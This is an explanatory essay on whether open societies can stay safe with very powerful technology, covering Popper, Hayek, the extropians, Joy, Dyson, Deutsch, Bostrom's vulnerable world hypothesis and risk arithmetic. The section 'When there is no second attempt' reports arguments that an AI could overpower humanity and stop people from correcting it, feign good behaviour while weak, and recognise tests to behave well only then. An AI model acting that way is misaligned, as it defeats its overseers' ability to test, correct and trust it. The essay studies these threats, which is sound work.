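# Can an open, decentralised society stay safe with very powerful technology? The critiques and the replies

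## The open-society ideal and how it is meant to keep power in check

An open society has free speech, free experiment, the rule of law and dispersed power, and its citizens can remove their rulers peacefully. The philosopher Karl Popper made the term famous with *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a defence of democracy that he wrote during the Second World War. In the 1990s the extropians, a largely libertarian transhumanist movement led by the philosopher Max More, took up the ideal. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human lifespan, intelligence and biology.

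Critics of the ideal, many of them transhumanists too, argue that its safeguards weaken or fail once a technology lets a few people cause mass harm, lets one party pull ahead of everyone else, or acts on its own. Defenders reply that free people build the best defences and that concentrated power is the greater danger. Much of the dispute is about which process is supposed to catch which kind of failure. Most of these processes come from the work of Popper and the economist Friedrich Hayek.

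### Bad rulers and scattered knowledge

Popper thought political philosophers should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule, as they had since Plato (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). In *On the Theory of Democracy*, an essay in Der Spiegel (1987), he divided all states into those whose people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those whose people can't. On this view, elections matter mainly because they threaten governments with removal. A government that can lose office has a strong reason to keep people content, but it loses that reason once it feels secure. The threat also depends on voters knowing whom to blame. Popper disliked proportional representation because coalitions blur responsibility and often let a party that has just lost votes stay in power with a small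 partner. He preferred two large parties, though American voters face much the same problem whenever different parties hold the presidency and Congress.

Popper treated policies the same way. He used the term "piecemeal social engineering" for changing one institution at a time, watching what happens and adjusting. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that every reform has unforeseen effects, and that when planners change everything at once, nobody can trace an effect to its cause. Remaking a whole society also takes concentrated power, which silences the critics who could tell the planners that the plan is failing. Soviet collectivisation of agriculture, which led to some 10 million deaths, looks like a clear example of these problems. Yet while Popper was writing his two political books, he counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, which suggests that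 it is easier to tell a modest experiment from a leap afterwards.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had a different reason for dispersing decisions. He argued that no one place ever holds all the facts an economy runs on. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows about openings that will be gone next month. Such knowledge is local and short-lived, and it is lost when a statistician combines cases for a central office. So the decision has to rest with the "man on the spot". He knows little about the rest of the world, but he can learn what he needs from prices. If a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, its price rises. Its users economise without needing to know why, demand shifts to substitutes and then to substitutes for the substitutes, and tens of thousands of people move in the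 right direction without anyone ordering them to.

Hayek's argument is narrower than its admirers sometimes suggest. He granted that a well-chosen body of experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge. His argument concerns knowledge of local circumstances, so it does not directly support letting everyone use a dangerous technique. The price of tin, his example, also contains no information about harm to people who neither buy nor sell it.

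### How the ideal became a transhumanist principle

The extropians began much closer to Hayek than to Popper. In *The Extropian Principles*, version 2.6, More (1996) listed "Spontaneous Order" as the fifth of five principles, meaning order that grows out of many people's separate choices, with no designer. *Order Without Orderers*, an essay from the movement's magazine *Extropy* that a blog reposted in 2023, presented this idea as a safety measure of sorts. It argued that because transhumanists want powerful technologies and enormous social changes, they should think about the constraints on how they pursue them, and that spontaneous ordering is one such constraint.

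In version 3.0, More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, put "Open Society" in its place.

| | 1996: "Spontaneous Order" | 1998: "Open Society" |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | The free market embodies the principle | No attachment to any particular economic structure |
| Government | Humanity is "evolving away from" democracy, towards many autonomous agents coordinated by the economy | Rule of law, binding legislators and enforcers too |
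| Experts | No use for central control by self-proclaimed experts | No use for *coercive* central control by them |
| Hierarchies | Voluntary institutions as opposed to rigid hierarchies | Hierarchies are acceptable while members are free to leave |
| Reading list | Neither Popper nor Hayek | Both |

More explained the change in a message to the Extropians' mailing list in October 1998. Comments on his first draft had made him think again, and one correspondent, J. Maxwell Legg, was proposing an economy without money. More still believed that markets in some form were usually the best way of organising things, but he no longer wanted to make that belief essential. He would accept any economic order that preserved freedom, experimentation and improvement, which ruled out "a Stalinist transhumanism". Another of his messages shows that he had earlier planned to use a principle of "Self-Ownership"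 instead. His focus had thus moved from protecting the market, in 1996, to protecting the capacity to try things and correct them, which is Popper's idea, down to the word "piecemeal".

In both versions, More wrote that no group of experts can understand and control a whole economy and society. In 1998 he added that the society is "composed of other individuals like themselves". The argument then depends on a rough equality between the planners and the people they plan for, which is awkward for a movement that hoped to create superhuman intelligence.

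In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) softened two of his earlier positions that bear on safety. In 1998 he called the coercive suppression of bad ideas more dangerous than the ideas themselves, but in 2003 he wrote that suppression "can be as dangerous". He had also rejected coercion for the common good without qualification, but now rejected it for mature, sound minds "outside the realm of self-protection". Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders is about how far self-protection extends when a neighbour might be able to create a plague.

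### Four things that "open" can mean

Christof Royer concedes in the introduction to *Open Society Unresolved*, edited with Liviu Matei, that the founders of the open-society idea defined it vaguely if at all, and that its meaning has stayed elusive. In arguments about technology, four meanings of "open" tend to appear together. The word can refer to a free political order, with elections, rights and law; the free circulation of knowledge, so that anyone may publish and criticise; wide access to a technology, so that anyone may own or run it; or many centres of power, none of which can command all the others.

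People often accept one of these and refuse another. A physicist may want the theory of nuclear fission in every library and no enriched uranium in private hands. Popper defended a free political order, but he also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from most of the world by force. In a *Der Spiegel* interview of March 1992, translated into Spanish as *Entrevista con el filósofo Karl Raimund Popper*, he called stopping their spread the most important task of the moment. He wanted the civilised states to form a kind of intervention force to do this, and he was ready to make war for the sake of peace.

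In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek opposed any world body that would direct how nations use their resources, but he also thought that states with unfettered sovereignty could not keep the peace. He proposed a federal authority with mainly negative powers, able to say "no" when one country's actions would damage others. It would have to be strong enough to enforce the common rules but unable to use its strength for anything else. He also warned that measures capable of making war altogether impossible might turn out worse than war.

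So neither man gives much support to the view that an open society must let everybody have everything, or to the view that one dangerous technology is enough to justify general central control.

### Five safeguards and what each one needs

An open society relies on five processes to contain error and abuse. They often work together, but each depends on its own condition, so they can fail separately.

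An open society's most basic safeguard is its ability to correct mistakes. People try something, critics notice what went wrong, and someone with the authority to change course does so. In the version More liked, many groups try different solutions at once, which he called "social parallel processing". Both versions work only if people notice a mistake in time and enough people and institutions survive to fix it.

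Deterrence and defence deal with harm that somebody intends. Hayek observed that when we want to stop people killing each other, we give an authority the power to prevent it rather than just declaring that killing is undesirable. Most would-be wrongdoers fear punishment, and locks, guards and vaccines limit what the rest can do. This works as long as most attackers can be traced and care about their own fate, and the few who don't care can destroy only a little. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some attainable level of technology breaks these conditions and devastates civilisation by default, unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc, aims to preserve the conditions by speeding up protective technologies that work without central control.

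A third process, rivalry, is supposed to stop anyone from dominating. James Madison wrote of the American constitution that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Rivalry also checks states, though more loosely. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) lists what can happen to a country that stagnates or ruins its economy: competitors overtake it, neighbours invade or intervene, its people emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and happier societies nearby inspire reform or revolution. Rivalry works only if no one gains a lead too large for the others combined to resist, and if the rivals do not merge or collude.

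In July 1996 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote to the extropians' mailing list that free markets drift into monopoly or oligopoly, citing Microsoft. More (1996) replied on the list that competition from Netscape, Sun and others had just pushed Microsoft to open up its ActiveX standard, an unlikely move for a firm that could ignore the market. This was a fair answer about a leading firm that still had to worry about rivals, but it doesn't show that the market would restrain a firm without serious rivals.

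Competition can reward good conduct as well as prevent domination. A firm that cheats loses customers, and a community that mistreats its members loses them if they are free to leave. Popper noted that a party usually reforms itself after a disastrous defeat. But this works only if customers, voters and members can see the conduct and have somewhere else to go, and if careless competitors don't win before anyone notices. Bostrom saw no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures always push in desirable directions. He gives the example of arms races, in which competitors drive each other to an outcome none of them wants.

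Finally, rulers depend on the ruled. Madison called "a dependence on the people" the primary control on government. Popper's removable government makes this dependence formal, but it is older than elections. A ruler needs people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and clerks, and generally obey. Because people can refuse, even a dictator has to bargain a little. They keep that bargaining power only as long as the ruler cannot get the work and obedience from somewhere else.

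### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel (2000) returned to the extropians in *The Extropian Creed*, four years after the Microsoft exchange. He shared most of their technological hopes and their irritation when governments stopped people from experimenting on their own minds and bodies. But he objected to combining those hopes with what he saw as a simplistic and uncompassionate libertarianism, and wanted the combination opposed "with great vigor". He quoted the new open-society wording but was not reassured by it, because in his experience the vast majority of extropians wanted to abolish government totally or nearly so.

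Goertzel's evidence is mostly anecdotal. The roboticist Hans Moravec told an interviewer in 1993 that the socioeconomic implications of robots were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel's late friend Sasha Chislenko, who was generous in private life, once proposed, half joking, to meter air and let those who couldn't pay suffocate. When Goertzel suggested on the mailing list that compassion might be an ethical universal, he got some flames and a few Ayn Rand-style refutations before the discussion moved on. He thought the claim that unregulated technology would eventually enrich everyone was plausible but wrong. It bothered him more that extropian writers gave the point so little attention.

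Goertzel's account of the movement is thin and in one place doubtful. He reported that extropian doctrine ruled out socialists, but in 1998 More had welcomed a moneyless economy as long as it left people free. Moravec's remark about the rocket still counts against the political theory, because a society built on voluntary exchange protects only people who have something to exchange. If machines come to do all the useful work, the man at the air meter has nothing to offer or withhold and must rely on kindness. In response, Goertzel called for a "humanist transhumanism" but did not specify its institutions.

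### The opposite pole, and who stands where

The opposite of dispersed power is what Bostrom named a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The term covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Only some singletons are the opposite of a free political order, since the inhabitants of others might vote. Hayek's federation, which could forbid but not direct, would not be a singleton.

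A singleton is attractive because it could solve coordination problems, ending arms races that independent powers cannot end among themselves. But Bostrom warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad", with no neighbours left to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. In 2005 he thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually.

Bostrom, the central critic in this debate, knew the ideal closely. More thanks a "Nicholas Bostrom" for comments on drafts of the 1998 principles. Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his views more. In 2000 Goertzel described him as a libertarian extropian who wanted to build a self-improving AI and let it solve the other problems. Yudkowsky has since reversed himself on AI "very radically", according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, an account of his recent debate with More and two other veterans of the list, and his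 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. More still supports the open society, and Buterin wants stronger defences without central control. *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (dw2, 2026) represents transhumanists who look to public institutions, and discusses how the world can constrain its most reckless and malicious members without burdening everyday life. Popper and Hayek would probably have recognised this problem, since each was willing to use force to uphold a short list of prohibitions.

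## Learning by trial and error, and mistakes that cannot be repaired

An open society's most basic safeguard is correcting its mistakes, and in aviation this has mostly worked well. In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean and killed 35 people. The airline stopped its Comet flights, modified the aircraft and put them back into service in March, although nobody yet knew the cause. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21 people. Investigators found the cause only after this second crash, when they put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly to imitate flights until the metal cracked from fatigue. Designers have built against fatigue ever since.

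For trial and error to work, the harm has to be visible, limited and slower than the response. A wreck is visible, but a chemical that causes cancer thirty years later may escape notice. The Comet crashes were limited because the investigators, the designers and the rest of the industry survived to learn from them. One crash also does not cause others. During a response that takes ten weeks, a faulty heater that injures ten people a week will injure about a hundred, while an infection that starts with ten people and doubles every week will reach about 10,000.

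### Joy's call to give up some research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce harms too large and too fast for learning by trial and error. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired, Joy (2000) pointed out that a bomb goes off once, whereas an engineered organism or a tiny robot may copy itself. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. He expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals.

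Joy took his worst case from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial "bacteria" tough enough to outcompete real ones and turn the biosphere to dust within days. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start this. Free critics would help little, because there would be no time to act on what they reported.

Joy rejected defences as a solution. Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He expected shields against the other technologies to come too late and to have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. The only alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their "pursuit of certain kinds of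 knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. He admitted that technologies with large commercial markets would be harder to give up. Inspectors would have to check companies on an unprecedented scale, and people would resist the loss of privacy.

Joy quoted Churchill's joke that Americans always do the right thing after examining every other alternative, which is a fair description of trial and error. He worried that, with very powerful technology, trying one of the other alternatives first might remove the chance to do the right thing.

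He thought a breakthrough to self-copying nanomachines was quite likely within twenty years, but none had come by 2020. A government that had followed his advice would have restricted a whole field to prevent a machine that nobody could build. His fear of an engineered plague has held up better. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, notes that many people now see engineered pathogens as the most imminent of the catastrophic risks.

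### More's reply and the Proactionary Principle

Max More answered Joy within weeks, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment could not work because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military uses. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If only careful people stopped, the power would pass to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should speed up and be the first to understand how to disable an engineered pathogen or a runaway machine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), also considered the technologies inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight.

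More did accept what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, in which developers avoid an inherently dangerous design when a safer one is available. Drexler, for example, recommended nanomachines that stop working without an ingredient that is rare in nature.

This is a strong argument against stopping unilaterally, but it is weaker when the danger is an accident. Drexler's dust would be just as deadly if it escaped from a well-meaning laboratory in a free country, and a faster programme means more laboratories. The defence would also have to exist before the first escape.

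More's second argument was ethical. Disease and ageing kill people every day, which he called a "serial extinction", and every delay in curing them means more deaths. Joy's essay gives these deaths little weight. But More also wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, that would not make it the most ethical choice, because mere survival is not enough. This is an odd argument for someone who values progress, since extinction would end progress. Someone who hopes for a lot from the future has more to lose if humanity dies out.

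In 2004, after an Extropy Institute summit, More turned his view into a general rule. The precautionary principle, in the 1999 version he criticised, calls for protective measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even before scientists have established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, and *The Proactionary Principle* moved that burden to whoever wants to restrict the activity. More thought the older principle would have kept people from chlorinating water or using X-rays, and that it ignored the dangers of nature and of inaction. He preferred "learning by acting", with compensation and repair for any resulting harm.

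At first, More's rule listed duties only for people proposing restrictions. By July 2005, version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) also placed responsibilities on people who develop and deploy technologies. In November, his ten-part *Proactionary Principle* (2005) added a requirement to set a date for revisiting each decision.

For pesticides or a new drug this is mostly good sense, since a ban has victims too. It fares badly with a harm that ends the process of learning:

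- More ranked "known and proven threats" above hypothetical ones. A catastrophe that leaves no survivors is hypothetical until it happens, and afterwards nobody can move it up the list.
- He also ranked irreversible effects above passing ones, but put this at the end of his list of priorities, beside a preference for more certain threats over less certain ones. He gave no rule for a threat that is irreversible and uncertain.
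- He would consider restrictions only where harm is both severe and significantly probable. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin might not count as significant. Yet a civilisation that takes about 700 such chances, each independent of the others, has only an even chance of surviving them all.
- He admired the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause. David Forrest, whom Joy cites in a note, had observed that no developer could ever cover the cost of a destroyed biosphere. There would be no court to award it either.

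Max More could have exempted such harms from his burden of proof. He would then have had to say how plausible a catastrophe must be to qualify, and he and Joy would have disagreed about that threshold.

### Dyson's appeal to Milton

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. The organisers had asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian position to make the debate interesting. In his 2003 account in The New York Review of Books, he agreed that the dangers Joy described were real but strongly opposed his remedies, above all the censorship of scientific inquiry.

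Dyson relied on John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), which argued against making printers obtain a licence before they could publish. Writing in a century of religious wars, Milton thought books could be dangerous, and compared them to the dragon's teeth of Greek myth, which sprang up as armed men. He wanted the authorities to watch the effects of books and "thereafter" suppress the bad ones. Dyson stressed the word "thereafter" and suggested replacing "book" with "experiment". Kevin Finneran summarised the position in *Weapons and Hope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003): people should proceed, and deal with dangers when they emerge.

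An essay in Salon (2003) went further. Its author expected individuals to trade knowledge of how to kill large numbers of people as easily as playing cards, but was still prepared to live in that world, believing that the open pursuit of knowledge would be the best defence against such threats.

The analogy with books has a weakness that Dyson did not discuss. A book does its damage through readers, who can argue with it or put it down, whereas a microbe can harm people without their agreement. Acting "thereafter" is also a good policy only if somebody is left to act. Terrible as the Thirty Years' War was, Europe still had people afterwards who could decide which doctrines had been worth the harm.

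Dyson's best evidence also counts against Milton's position. When biologists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a moratorium. Biologists everywhere stopped these experiments for ten months while two international conferences worked out rules, which set levels of containment for different risks and forbade the most dangerous experiments. Dyson reported that no serious health hazard had arisen in the following twenty-five years. This was restraint in advance, because the biologists acted before a spliced organism had harmed anyone. It was also voluntary, partial and open to revision, and it left people free to study the subject. Dyson had found something better than either extreme, but it worked among a fairly small group of professionals who knew one another's work, and Joy's "extreme individuals" would not take part in such an agreement.

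Biological weapons are a harder test of relinquishment. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for other countries. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban but violated it on a large scale until the country collapsed in 1991. This is close to what More predicted, since the careful side stopped and the other carried on. Yet Dyson judged the world far better off with the ban, because without it nobody would have legal grounds to object to such a programme. He seems right, but the Soviet violations suggest that relinquishment only reduces a danger, and Joy's worst case would require removing it.

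### Deutsch: more knowledge, sooner

The physicist David Deutsch makes an ambitious case for trial and error, notably in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Like Popper, he judges institutions by how well they correct mistakes, and he adds that disasters come from not knowing enough. People have frozen to death on top of the materials for a fire because they did not know how to light one. He argues that a society cannot make itself safe by slowing or stopping progress, because the next plague or asteroid may come anyway, and the society will know less about how to stop it.

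He applies the same reasoning to enemies. Groups that want to destroy a civilisation tend to hold beliefs that nobody may criticise, which makes them bad at discovering things. An open society can correct its ideas, so on this view its main protection is that it makes discoveries faster than its enemies do. Restrictions on research would then weaken the side that benefits most from research.

Deutsch is right that caution is also risky, and Joy had no good answer to the objection that giving up a science could leave us without the cure for a natural plague. But an attacker doesn't have to be good at discovery. As Joy noted, ideas can be copied freely, and a dogmatic group needs only one finished technique from the society it hates. A defender's greater knowledge won't help if it doesn't include what is needed to stop a particular attack when it comes.

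A "recipe for ruin", in Nielsen's terms, is a simple and cheap procedure by which a small group with ordinary resources could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Whether something is such a recipe depends partly on what people have already built, so the order of inventions matters. A working missile shield reduces the danger from long-range missiles if it exists before many countries have them, but it may come too late afterwards. This supports Deutsch's view, since knowledge acquired in the right order can make a recipe harmless. But Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes, which remain extremely hard to defend against whatever else people know. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research leading to it. He finds that example implausible, but thinks a self-copying machine that is easy to make and hard to stop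 is plausible.

Deutsch himself limits his argument to innovations that do not destroy the growth of knowledge. He holds that the harm from these is finite, while the good may be unlimited. Joy's argument is about innovations that would destroy the growth of knowledge.

### When there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a former extropian, believes that a mistake in aligning artificial superintelligence could not be repaired. By superintelligence he means an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, and aligning it means making it reliably pursue what its makers intend. He argues this in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) and in his 2025 book with Nate Soares.

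While an AI is too weak to overpower humanity, its makers can test it, find faults and retrain it. At some point an AI becomes strong enough to overpower humanity. The alignment method has to work on the first such AI, because if it fails, the AI can stop people from fixing it. All the evidence that the method works comes from weaker systems, which may have behaved well only because they could not have got away with misbehaving. Yudkowsky thinks researchers would solve the problem if they could fail as often as they needed to, as they have in other sciences. If the Comet engineers had faced this problem, they would have been allowed only their first repair, which was the wrong one.

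The physicists who prepared the first atomic test took a gamble of this sort. Joy recounts that they worried it might set fire to the atmosphere. They could not find out by trying, so they calculated, and a revised estimate put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. They could use a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, but researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a trained AI system will do in circumstances it has never encountered.

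In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that there is a first critical attempt, but disputed that earlier experiments teach little about it. Researchers can look for deception in weaker models, or create it on purpose, and see which methods catch it. How much they learn depends on how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. If abilities grow gradually, there will be many near-misses to study, but if they jump, or if models learn to recognise tests and behave well during them, the record will make the systems look safer than they are.

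More had proposed a different solution in 2000. He hoped people would absorb advances in computing into their own bodies and organisations so quickly that there would be no "us-versus-them". That might reduce the danger of a machine acting against its makers, but not the danger from the machine's power, because, as Nielsen points out, a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do immense harm for a doomsday cult.

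Yudkowsky's argument is sound if some system could overpower everyone at once and nobody could stop it once it had begun to try. Both conditions are disputable. But defenders of trial and error may be unable to recognise the critical attempt beforehand, because it could look like one more product release after a long series of successful ones.

### Dynamism and resilience

Some recent writers, including Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accept that a few failures may be final but do not want to organise all of society around them. Toner's *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Postrel favours "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, over "stasis", a regulated world that values stability and control. She still wants rules, but ones that let people act on their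 own knowledge and combine simple units in many ways. These rules also make commitments enforceable, protect criticism and competition, and allow groups to write more specific rules of their own.

Toner thinks people who work on AI safety favour stasis too much. Her examples include the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better, the 2023 campaign to license the most advanced models, and Nick Bostrom's suggestion that some inventions would require worldwide surveillance. She prefers transparency, whistleblower protections and independent audits. She also values openly available models, though she would add some precautionary steps before the most advanced ones are released.

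Most of these measures make harm visible sooner. An audit or a whistleblower can reveal a fault that a company would rather hide, as critics in an open society are meant to do. The measures do much less to reduce or slow the harm, which Toner acknowledges. She grants that catastrophic misuse or an AI takeover could be "game over for dynamism". She adds that if people prevent such a catastrophe by massively concentrating power, they may still lose the ability to experiment and correct mistakes. Joy treated this danger mainly as a problem of privacy.

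Toner responds by doubting that many technologies are purely destructive. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Toner thinks there are probably many dark grey balls, whose danger depends on how society handles them, and that we shouldn't treat them all as black. She candidly adds in a footnote that if truly black balls exist, humanity is probably doomed. Her argument makes sense as a warning against applying emergency measures to everything, but whoever develops a technology has to judge how dangerous it is before anyone has seen what it does.

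In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on surviving the harm. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available, so they do not want to depend on every model being well behaved or on keeping models away from bad people. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. They call resilience the most neglected part of those defences today.

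They also expect society to change more slowly than the technology. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, and rejected the idea that it is something like a separate species. If they are right, many of AI's effects will arrive slowly enough for institutions to notice and respond.

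The delays may hold back defence more than attack, though. A hospital has to test a drug, train its staff and find the money, while somebody who wants to spread a disease can skip all of that. The delays would also matter less if AI began to automate AI research and its abilities rose very quickly. To test for this, Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers, although AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, as an early warning.

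Resilience cannot help after a total loss, but it can keep some disasters from becoming total losses. A country with stockpiled masks, fast vaccine production and offline copies of its records might recover from a plague or a computer attack that would destroy a less prepared one. But it has to pay for these preparations in advance, and More's list of priorities puts a plague that has not happened yet below the diseases that people already have.

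## When one person or a small group could do mass harm

Resilience also depends on how often disasters come. A country that recovers from one engineered plague may not recover if another arrives six months later, and plagues would probably come more often if more people could start them. Police and courts have never stopped every would-be killer. Open societies have lived with this because small groups undeterred by punishment could usually kill only a few people, and at worst a few thousand. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if such a group could kill millions.

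### The black ball and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. So far, people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or are mixed blessings, but no black ones. He attributes this to luck, because people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

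In that world Szilard has to keep his discovery secret. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing but doesn't explain why, most will ignore him, and if he explains, more people will know the secret. If he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, universities close their physics departments, and some of the dismissed physicists work out what was so dangerous. Sooner or later somebody talks, or a scientist abroad makes the same discovery. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but it could hardly get rid of all the metal.

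Bostrom imagines a world where nuclear bombs are easy to make. In the version he calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. The survivors live under constant surveillance, without electricity or glass, and the authorities execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb. The real world avoided this because fissile material happens to be hard to make.

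The vulnerable world hypothesis is a general form of this story. According to this hypothesis, if technological development continues, humanity will eventually attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the world as it is now, and Bostrom defines it by three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent virtually all illegal acts by small groups, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where countries see their vital security at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual,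 would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Covid-19 killed well under one per cent of the world's population. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies, namely much stronger policing and global governance.

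Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Saying that nobody has ever seen a black ball therefore does not refute his position.

He distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to devastate civilisation.
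- Type 2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors, such as states, are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it.
- Type 2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the total is devastating.
- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": people sensibly decide to use a technology that has a hidden flaw, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter.

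Hidden flaws do occur. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of about 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

"Easy nukes" is the case that most directly threatens an open society, because the danger comes from ordinary people having access to a technique. The more damage a technique does, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. He thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years if the same work could produce an organism that kills billions after a single release.

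### How small chances add up

Bostrom argues from the law of large numbers that if enough people can destroy a city, some of them will, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity.

Suppose that N people are able to cause a disaster, that each has a yearly chance p of trying, and that each attempt succeeds with chance s. One person then causes a disaster in a given year with probability ps. The chance that none of them does so in T years is (1 − ps) raised to the power NT, which is very close to exp(−NpsT) when ps is small. So the chance of at least one disaster is about

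1 − exp(−NpsT)

Let p be one in a million and s one in ten. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster.

| Capable people (N) | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99% |

In the bottom row, only one of the million capable people attempts mass harm in a typical year, and nine out of ten attempts fail. Even so, at least one attempt is almost certain to succeed over a working lifetime.

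The chance of a disaster depends only on the product of the four numbers, so cutting each attempt's chance of success by nine-tenths helps as much as keeping the technique from nine-tenths of the people who could use it, or dissuading nine-tenths of those who would try. An open society can therefore intervene in several places and doesn't have to choose surveillance. But modest reductions achieve little when the product is large. With a million capable people over fifty years, halving the number of attempts lowers the chance of a disaster only from 99 to 92 per cent.

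Sotos (2017), a physician with the California National Guard, had already built a model of this kind in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long civilisations last once they can send signals to the stars. In the model, E is the number of people, groups or states able to end their civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that a given one of them does so. Half of all such civilisations would be gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years.

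He put the present value of E at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000 papers with some 1.56 million different author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more papers. If a future discovery allowed all 180,000 people to end civilisation, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year, his formula would give civilisation a median survival time of about 39 years.

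Sotos also considered a milder case, with 10,000 capable people and the same yearly chance. The median is then about 700 years, but the risk in the first ten years is already one per cent. In his most worrying case, hospitals employ a million people who engineer viruses every working day to treat cancer. The risk would stay within one per cent a decade only if each person's yearly chance were below one in a billion, which he called "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

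His count of authors is a weak guide to E. He defines E to include only people who can both make the weapon and deliver it, and publishing five papers on genetic techniques doesn't show that someone can do either. He conceded that far fewer people engineer organisms. The 180,000 are better understood as people who could probably learn a dangerous technique quickly if somebody found one.

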